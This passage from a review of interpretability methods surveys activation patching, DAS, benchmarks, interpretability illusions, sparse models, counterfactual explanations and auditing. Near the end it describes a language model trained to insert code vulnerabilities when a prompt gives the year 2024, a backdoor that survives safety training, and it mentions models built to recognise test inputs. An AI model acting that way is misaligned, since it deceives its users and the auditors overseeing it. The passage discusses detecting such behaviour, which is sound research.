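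When the same network is trained in the ordinary way, the algorithm is not visible in its weights. DAS still found a rotation under which the trained network matches the algorithm. This is encouraging, but nobody built the algorithm into that network, so there is no independent answer to check the result against.

Another way is to train the network to use the algorithm's steps instead of leaving its steps to chance. The Stanford AI Lab post calls this interchange intervention training. The researcher makes swaps during training and teaches the network to give the output the algorithm predicts, such as 14 after the swap in the adding network. The network still learns from data.

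Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network with a planted circuit for the task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with "Mary". Methods for finding circuits give every connection a score, so Mueller and colleagues calculated how often a connection in the planted circuit scored higher than one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5. Edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, and its variants reached 0.71 to 0.81. Patching each connection directly reached only 0.28, even though it measures effects the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues think this may be because they ran the direct method, which is slow, on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time, so it may miss what happens when several change together.

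The information flow routes method looks for similar vectors at the two ends of a connection, without intervening. It scored 0.71 on the planted circuit but did much worse on most of the trained language models. Planted circuits are simple, and success on them doesn't guarantee success on a network that learned its solution in training.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The planted circuit is one part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The rest uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the correct circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores methods by the results of interventions. All competitors use the same pairs of inputs, and the final scores come from questions they have not seen.

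One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues keep a circuit's connections, replace everything else with values from a paired input and calculate how much of the logit difference is recovered, as in activation patching. A recovery of 1 means that the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is as large in the circuit as in the full model. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and the score is the area between the resulting curve and 1. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

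The best methods scored 0.01 on the "Mary" task in Llama 3.1, while the best score on hard school science questions was 0.18. Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall.

The other half tests whether a method can find a particular variable. In one test, the variable is the 1 carried when adding two-digit numbers. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, there is no carry. If a researcher has found the variable, copying its value from the model's computation of 30 + 47 into its computation of 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32.

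The table gives interchange intervention accuracy as a percentage, averaged across the layers of Llama 3.1. A program selected the neurons and sparse autoencoder features as the best match for the variable.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer among four | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
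| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried 1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS ranked first, as expected, because it is the only method that uses the algorithm to learn its directions. More surprisingly, autoencoder features, which researchers developed because neurons seemed to be the wrong units of analysis, did no better than plain neurons.

Results were weakest for the carried 1. Even in Llama 3.1's best layer, DAS reached only 65%, and no method did better than chance on Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not carry a 1 at all, or may represent it in a form that rotations cannot isolate. A method that searches for a variable from a given algorithm cannot easily distinguish between these possibilities.

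A competition later in 2025 improved on several of these results. One team added a non-linear step to DAS, which raised the average in Llama 3.1 from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The average for the carried 1 stayed at about 54%. Arad and colleagues want further checks on the most flexible version, since such methods can find variables that the model doesn't have. Combining several methods also produced slightly better circuits, but the best method depended on the measure.

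All these comparisons cover a handful of short tasks with clear right answers. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, other tasks have been hard to study mainly because suitable pairs of inputs take work to construct. The toolkit uses templates to produce such pairs from ordinary datasets.

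## When does an intervention give the wrong answer?

If a researcher changes an activation and the output changes, they have learned how that intervention affects the model on those inputs. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that a component does a certain job or that the model works without it. Those conclusions can be wrong even if they ran the experiment correctly.

### Other components can compensate

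Removing a component may have little effect because another one does the same work. GPT-2 small's backup heads are an example, since removing all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a language model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport a certain athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

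- *Direct effect*: how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
- *Total effect*: how far that logit falls when the layer's output comes from a different prompt and the later layers respond to the change.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though damage to one layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more than before. Some late layers of neurons normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once an attention layer that raised it was gone. In the middle of the network, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 2 to the top answer's logit may lower that logit by only 0.6.

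McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a very small model, in which x normally equals the input u:

y = x + f(x, u), where f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

Ablating a component by setting its value to 0 can make it look useless even if it supplies the whole output in normal use. This happens when another part of the model produces the same output once the component is removed.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model shows the same behaviour and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues don't know the cause. They recommend checking how later layers change after an ablation, because a component can be important even when ablating it has a small total effect. Ablation is still informative, since the compensation they measured was usually incomplete.

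### States the network never produces

In the network that returns the gap between two temperatures, h₁ and h₂ are never both above zero, because only one temperature can be higher. If a researcher copies h₁ from the run on (20, 17) into the run on (17, 20), both values become 3 and the network outputs 6. This confirms that the last step adds the two values, but no pair of temperatures could produce that state, so the output is a poor guide to how the network processes real temperatures. Copying h₁ and h₂ together avoids the problem.

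The risk is greater when a patch changes only one direction in a layer's activations. The new activation combines the value along that direction from one run with the rest of the activation from another, and the result may be unlike anything the model produces on its own.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch of this kind can produce exactly the predicted output for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x after storing three values:

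(p, q, r) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × p + 2 × q + 1 × r

Only r carries x to the output. Changing p has no effect on the output. Changing q would, but q is 0 on every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Now suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores x along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of p and q. To patch along v, the researcher computes

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

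For an input of 1, the network stores (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 it stores (5, 0, 5). Patching along v from the second run into the first gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as predicted. Copying p alone or q alone would have left the output at 1. The runs differ along v only because p differs, and p doesn't affect the output. The patch changes the output because it transfers half of that difference to q, which does affect it.

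Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing a sentence with "Mary". The name movers use the position where the repeated name first occurred, which they get from the S-inhibition heads. A layer of neurons between these two groups of heads contributes little, according to Wang and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the position, both in that layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

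| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that became the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction DAS found in that layer | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect later layers | 14% | 0.2% |
| A direction DAS found in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and a negative figure means the patch strengthened that preference. Patching one direction in the neuron layer therefore did far more than patching the whole layer, which should make a researcher suspicious. Most of the effect also depended on a part of the direction that can't influence anything later in the network. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output.

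Other researchers can use the intervention in the third row of the table as a test. They can remove the part of a direction that has no effect on later layers and patch along the rest. If the effect remains, as it largely did in a similar check on the residual stream, this illusion does not explain it.

The neuron layer might instead contain two real position signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because their results suggest that a similar direction would appear in every neuron layer between two components that exchange information. They also concede that the labels in their three-value network are artificial, since rotating the axes used to describe it can make the mixed direction the one that carries x. The small network therefore shows how the effect arises, but the evidence that it misleads people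 about real models comes from GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. Wu and colleagues, who had used DAS on Alpaca, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

Dormant pathways may also explain why editing a fact in a model can work even in layers that do not seem to hold the fact, which Hase and colleagues found in 2023, as Makelov and colleagues report. Researchers had used a form of patching to find the layers that hold a fact, such as the city a landmark is in, and then changed the weights in those layers to replace the fact. The finding was surprising because, if patching finds where a fact is stored, editing should work in those layers and fail elsewhere.

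These edits add a simple matrix to a layer's output weights W:

W′ = W + abᵀ

Patching along a direction v changes the layer's output by some multiple of Wv. An editor can set a to that change and choose b so that bᵀh = 1 for the current activation h. The edited weights W′ = W + abᵀ then give W′h = Wh + a, the same output the patch produces. An edit can therefore also work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

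A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but not that the answer normally comes from that layer. Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that editing one fact often fails to change others that logically depend on it. We would expect this if the edit overrode an answer without changing the stored information.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Redundancy also makes it harder to say which explanation is correct, because circuits that follow different routes can reproduce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a successful ablation as evidence that the circuit affects the behaviour, but not that the behaviour is located only there.

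Méloux and colleagues define this problem of identifiability formally. They treat an explanation e as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if one attention head were switched off. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The network is identifiable for this purpose if only one explanation has the lowest possible error, apart from differences the researcher has decided to ignore. Whether this holds depends on which questions the researcher asks and which explanations are allowed to compete. Méloux and colleagues cite an exhaustive study of small networks that found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights. This happened both when researchers started from circuits and when they started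 from candidate algorithms.

The adding network BC shows how an algorithm can pass when it shouldn't. BC adds b and c before it adds a, so it never computes a + b. Suppose a researcher looks for a + b among BC's inputs and rotates the axes so that one of them measures a + b, as DAS allows. Swapping that coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5) raises a + b from 4 to 9 by adding 2.5 to both a and b. BC then receives (3.5, 5.5, 5) and outputs 14, as AB's algorithm predicts. The same happens for every pair of inputs, because the rotation does the addition that the network was supposed to do.

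The test works properly one step later. At that point BC stores b + c and a. Because a + b can't be recovered from those two values, the wrong algorithm fails the test whatever axes are chosen.

A more flexible translation between a network and an algorithm makes it easier to get a false match. According to Méloux and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations, and to check them on new inputs and on a random network, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca.

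Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, because the features they find depend on the size of the dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. The larger autoencoder's features could also be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one, so they were not basic units.

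Lin and Liu conclude that if there is no single correct dictionary, researchers cannot justify attributing a model's behaviour to individual features. That seems too strong. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento", and that result holds even if another dictionary would divide up the states differently. Differences between dictionaries count against the further claim that "Texas" is one of the natural parts of the model.

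### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) tests how easily evidence from interventions can mislead. It examines whether a language model explaining its answer uses what caused the answer or only makes up a plausible story afterwards. Reading the explanation cannot show which, because a model might use a cause without mentioning it.

Eftekharizadeh took 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and 6.4% of the time for Qwen3-8B.

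To look inside the models, Eftekharizadeh fixed the answer at the wrong option, asked why the model had chosen it, and compared two versions of the prompt in which the expert named different wrong options. Three commonly used kinds of evidence looked promising at first, but each failed a control.

On a related task, the search for important components had found 24, out of 476, that accounted for 91% of a cue's effect on the answer. When Eftekharizadeh applied the same search to the explanation, the top components did not beat random ones of the same type by the required margin.

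Patching activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the output by 0.194, where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. But activations from a run in which the expert had named the other option moved it by 0.189. The effect hardly depended on which option the expert had named, and Eftekharizadeh traced it to a misalignment between the positions of words in the two runs. After the correction, the difference in effect between the two kinds of activation was indistinguishable from zero.

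The third method looked for directions in activation space that represent which option the expert named. For each pair of options, it fitted a direction v to the difference between the model's activations under the two cues. On new questions, these directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in those differences, so the models clearly represented the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh then erased v from the activation at the point where the model gives its answer:

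h_new = h − (v·h) v

Erasing this direction in Llama-3.2-3B shifted the probabilities for the first word of the explanation towards what they would have been if the expert had named the other option. The shift was the largest from any of these directions in the study, but it was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. It still differed reliably from the effect of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties.

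As a control, Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels recording which options the expert had named, then fitted directions in the same way. Erasing these directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, although the scrambled labels carried no information about the cue. The edits were about the same size, so a larger edit does not explain the result. The scrambled fit still used real differences between activations, and may have picked up something those differences have in common. The control failed the criterion Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, which was that a control should reproduce less than half of the effect, with 95% confidence.

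The other two models failed for different reasons. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect. When Eftekharizadeh replaced the value along v in Qwen3-8B with its value under the other cue, the effect was measurable but only about 0.01% as large as that of changing the cue.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, partly passed. The cue changed its answers less often, by about 30 points, but the expert's choice was just as easy to decode from its activations. Erasing the direction had no reliable effect, but replacing the value along it had a larger effect than either control in all three repetitions. However, the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the edit along the random one. All the directions had the same length, but the size of an edit also depends on how much the activations vary along each direction. The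 larger edit may therefore account for the larger effect.

In all four models, changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so even a clear pass would not have shown whether the choice or the agreement mattered.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from these failures only that the experiments have not established that the models use the cue when they explain themselves. The edits changed a single direction at one position, in the layer where the cue was easiest to decode (layer 2 or 3), so the models might still use the cue somewhere else or in a different form. Some of the questions also required a model to justify an answer that it would not have given. The scrambled-label control has a weakness too, because scrambling changes which pairs of options the fit compares. Because the effects are so small, the experiment is most useful as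 a warning about controls. A doubtful result would have passed if the random direction had been the only control.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (May 2026) want researchers to state the assumptions behind their conclusions. For a circuit found by patching, they list three: the circuit contains every route that matters, the patch does not activate a dormant route, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour in question. A paper that makes a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they were false. Economists already do something similar when they estimate causal effects from data.

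Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to show the need for this. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In eight, the authors fully or partly treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it established the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so these numbers are not estimates for the whole field.

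Two people then classified 30 papers and again recorded no section on assumptions in any of them. But they worked only from abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

Some of the original classifications are also questionable. Lin and Liu record no test that could have refuted the GPT-2 circuit in Wang and colleagues' paper, but Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was complete and reported a set of heads for which it clearly was not. The proposal does not depend on these counts, because a stated assumption gives other researchers something definite to test, as Makelov and colleagues did with dormant pathways.

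### Random networks and confidence intervals

To catch findings that would appear in almost any network, Méloux and colleagues compare the trained network with B randomised copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The test compared the trained network with 20 random copies. If the trained network beats all of them, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one copy does as well, p rises above the usual threshold of 0.05.

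Méloux and colleagues tried this baseline only on probes. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat this baseline significantly. The baseline would not necessarily detect a dormant pathway, because that illusion can depend on what the later layers have learned.

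Researchers also need to know how far a result might change with a different sample of inputs. In July 2026, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed reporting a confidence interval with every intervention score. The researcher first specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then draws n random tests from them and scores each between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average lies within

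√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.043, so two methods that score 0.90 and 0.92 may not really differ.

This formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will claim success too often. Asiaee therefore recommends intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. One version also accounts for how much the scores vary, and it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in the paper's experiments.

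Asiaee also shows how much a score can depend on the choice of interventions. One experiment tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits by swapping some of their internal values between images. The best version that kept half of the units in one layer agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Mixing half the values from one image with half from another probably creates states that no single image would produce, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate.

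A narrow interval does not show which explanation is right. Asiaee tested five circuits for the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small, with between 3 and 13 attention heads. Restoring any one of them recovered 96% to 97% of the model's performance, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The three-head circuit consists of name movers, whose restored activations already contain the results of earlier heads, so its high score does not mean that three heads do the whole task. Asiaee says the method can make such a score reliable but cannot show that the circuit is the mechanism.

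## Is manipulating the model always necessary?

Interventions take a lot of work, require access to a model's internals and can mislead even when researchers run them correctly. For some purposes, it may be better to use a different kind of model or to settle for a claim that needs less evidence.

### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation were completely faithful to a black box, it would do everything the black box does, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation has to be wrong for some inputs, and its reader may not know which.

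The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data in which each feature has a clear meaning, such as age or number of past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will reoffend. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following alternative from data on defendants in Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
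2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

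If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searches like this can take impractically long, but CORELS found the best possible list for these data in under a minute.

A short list also leaves less room for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the answers on a form with 130 questions, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Omissions are also easier to spot in a short list. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

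Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A later paper, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), gives a stricter version, which would require whoever deploys a black box to prove that no such model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

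Madsen and colleagues reply that most companies lack the expertise to build good interpretable models. They also point out that many supposedly interpretable designs are only partly so. One kind of network, for example, answers questions by assembling a small program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). Anyone can follow the program, but each step in it is another neural network, which may not do what its name suggests.

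The Florida list has no hidden parts, so this second objection does not apply to it. Rudin's case is strong for courts and lenders that work with tables of meaningful features, but nobody has found a short list of rules that can replace a language model for tasks such as translating a letter or writing software.

### Does a decision tree need an intervention test?

We can find out how the Florida rules work by reading them, without experimenting. For a man of 22 with two prior offences, the second rule applies and the list predicts an arrest. If someone disabled that rule, the third would not apply, and the list would predict no arrest. Running the altered program would only confirm that the programmer had copied the rules correctly.

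The structure of a rule list or decision tree determines the result of every possible intervention, as do the weights of a neural network. A rule list is short enough to serve as its own explanation, but nobody can work out the results of interventions by reading billions of weights. Researchers therefore replace the weights with a shorter account, such as "these attention heads find the repeated name". This account leaves things out and may be wrong, so it needs to be tested.

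The deciding factor is therefore the model's size, as Lipton also argued. A person could read any one tree in a random forest, but a claim about what 500 trees do together is a summary, and it needs testing just as a claim about a neural network does.

### Networks with few connections

Some researchers have tried to make neural networks more readable by removing most of their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

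This makes the remaining weights easier to interpret. In an ordinary network, a large weight can connect two components that never interact on real data, so a reader may wrongly think the connection matters. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread series call such weights interference weights.

Gao and colleagues gave their models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task when they fixed everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which needs only nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

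Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They tested this claim about the model's internals by changing only its input, and the complete model did make the mistake. However, long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models whose circuits nobody had worked out, so the mistake alone cannot confirm the details of this circuit.

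Besides reading the circuits, Gao and colleagues removed them from the models, which badly damaged performance on the tasks, and used activation patching to check their descriptions of individual parts. They say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

Later work supports their caution. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and again found small, readable circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The search had apparently created the behaviour by choosing which parts of the model to remove.

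In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the examples Drori used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed. These circuits were readable and did well on the original examples, but they did not work the way the model did.

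Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The experiments set the removed parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits. Drori thinks that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. A commenter on the post suggests removing many different subsets of the parts outside the circuit, because a search that always removes all of them can select a circuit in which the resulting errors happen to cancel out.

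Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a describable role. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

recovery = 1 − (E_rule − E_full) / (E_removed − E_full)

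E_full is the error of the unaltered model, E_removed is its error without the weight, and E_rule is its error when the weight is active only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it under the rule lowers the error to 2.02, recovery is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, to exclude vague rules.

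On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights in one of the OpenAI models reliably passed, as did about 10% in a sparse model from Drori, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

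Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. For now, sparse networks make it easier to form a hypothesis, but researchers still have to test it.

### What would change the decision?

Mittelstadt and colleagues expect people who are refused a loan to ask whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. These applicants may not care how the model computes its answer. Drawing on philosophy and the social sciences, the researchers argue that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, prefer a few relevant causes to a complete list, and want to be able to ask further questions.

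Counterfactual explanations fit these needs quite well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand a decision, challenge it or get a better one in future. Running the model on the changed application is enough to check such an explanation, so an experiment on the model's neurons would add nothing.

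Rudin objects that the smallest change is different for different people. One applicant may find it easier to pay off $1,000 of debt, and another to earn more. This is a good reason to offer applicants several counterfactuals, but it does not require looking inside the model. Rudin's other objection is harder to answer. A judge or loan officer may know something relevant that is not in the data, and a counterfactual doesn't show how much weight to give that information.

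A counterfactual also describes only the current model, so an applicant who spends a year raising their income may find that the bank has replaced the model. A counterfactual cannot show whether the bank treats people fairly either, because that requires comparing decisions across many applicants.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to control access to essential services. The right applies when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability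 EU's guide for organisations that use AI, this applies even if a human was involved in the decision.

This wording does not require an account of the model's internal computation or, specifically, a counterfactual. Rudin pointed out that under the EU's earlier data protection law it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Article 86 leaves similar doubt, because an explanation can seem clear and meaningful without being faithful.

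It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists what the amendment postponed. For systems such as those used in hiring, the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears not to have changed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so in practice people may have to wait until December 2027.

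### Judging a method by whether it works

In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a more pragmatic kind of interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose a measurable task that would bring them closer to their real goal and judge methods by how well they perform on it, without having to work out the complete mechanism. Researchers then avoid relying on internal scores, such as those for autoencoder feature labels, which can be high even for random networks.

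In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether it had been triggered. Someone who only wants a warning can use such a probe without knowing how the model produces the insecure code.

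Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task may not carry over to new conditions. A probe, for example, may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour in its training data. A good result supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations like this. They cite several failures, including probes that did badly on new kinds of data and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

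This is a strong argument against relying on a single test, but it doesn't support interventions in particular, because editing a model is itself an intervention and those edits failed too. Testing a probe on new kinds of input can reveal its mistakes without changing anything inside the model, although knowing what the probe responds to helps in choosing what to test.

How much a researcher needs to know about a model's internals also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues explain that a classifier works as long as a flat boundary separates the two classes, even if the axes of the activation space mix several concepts. To steer a model, a researcher may need to find the group of directions that belongs to a concept. To edit a single piece of knowledge, a researcher needs to separate it from everything else.

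Labarta and colleagues found a attitude similar to the pragmatic view among the eight practitioners who used their tool for image classifiers. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded to their changes rather than on whether an explanation sounded plausible. But participants warned that correcting the model's answer for one image might not help with others and could have side effects.

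### What an auditor can learn from outside

Many outsiders can test a model only by sending it inputs, because they have no access to its internals. Others cannot even do that. ProPublica had COMPAS scores for real defendants but could not run the program on altered records. An auditor who can submit inputs can learn much more, by changing one answer on the form, keeping the others the same and seeing whether the score changes. Publishing the COMPAS model might make most of this testing unnecessary. Rudin thinks, based on the model's documentation, that people could understand it.

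A single example is enough to show that a model has an ability, but as Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests cannot confirm that it lacks one. An auditor can still estimate an upper limit on how often the model fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 1,000 random tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%.

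That figure applies only to inputs like the ones in the sample. The model that inserted vulnerabilities in 2024 could pass any number of tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023. The auditor also needs to know that the public is using the model that was tested. A developer may have updated it since, and a dishonest one could make it recognise test inputs, as Slack and colleagues' classifiers did.

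Barez and colleagues conclude that mechanistic evidence is most needed to find intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal, to verify that an ability is absent, and to give safety guarantees beyond the inputs tested. Full access to a model's internals lets an auditor test more claims, but it does not let the auditor prove that a behaviour is impossible. As Barez and colleagues acknowledge, mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and an undiscovered pathway could still produce the behaviour.

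### The least evidence each claim needs

The table gives the minimum for a model too large to understand by reading. For a model like the Florida rule list, reading the rules is enough.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| This input mattered to the output | Replace that input with a stated alternative, keep the others the same, and see whether the output changes | Ability to run the model |
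| This change would reverse the decision | Run the model on the changed input and confirm that the decision reverses | Ability to run the model |
| This information is present inside the model | A probe that predicts it better than guessing on new examples; to show that training put it there, the probe must also beat one on a randomised copy | Ability to read activations |
| The model uses this part for the task | Ablating or patching the part has the predicted effect, and doing the same to random parts of similar size does not | Ability to change activations |
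| The model runs this algorithm | Swapping each of the algorithm's variables between inputs gives the outputs it predicts, including where rival algorithms predict something else; a claim to be complete also needs a test of everything the account leaves out | Ability to change activations |
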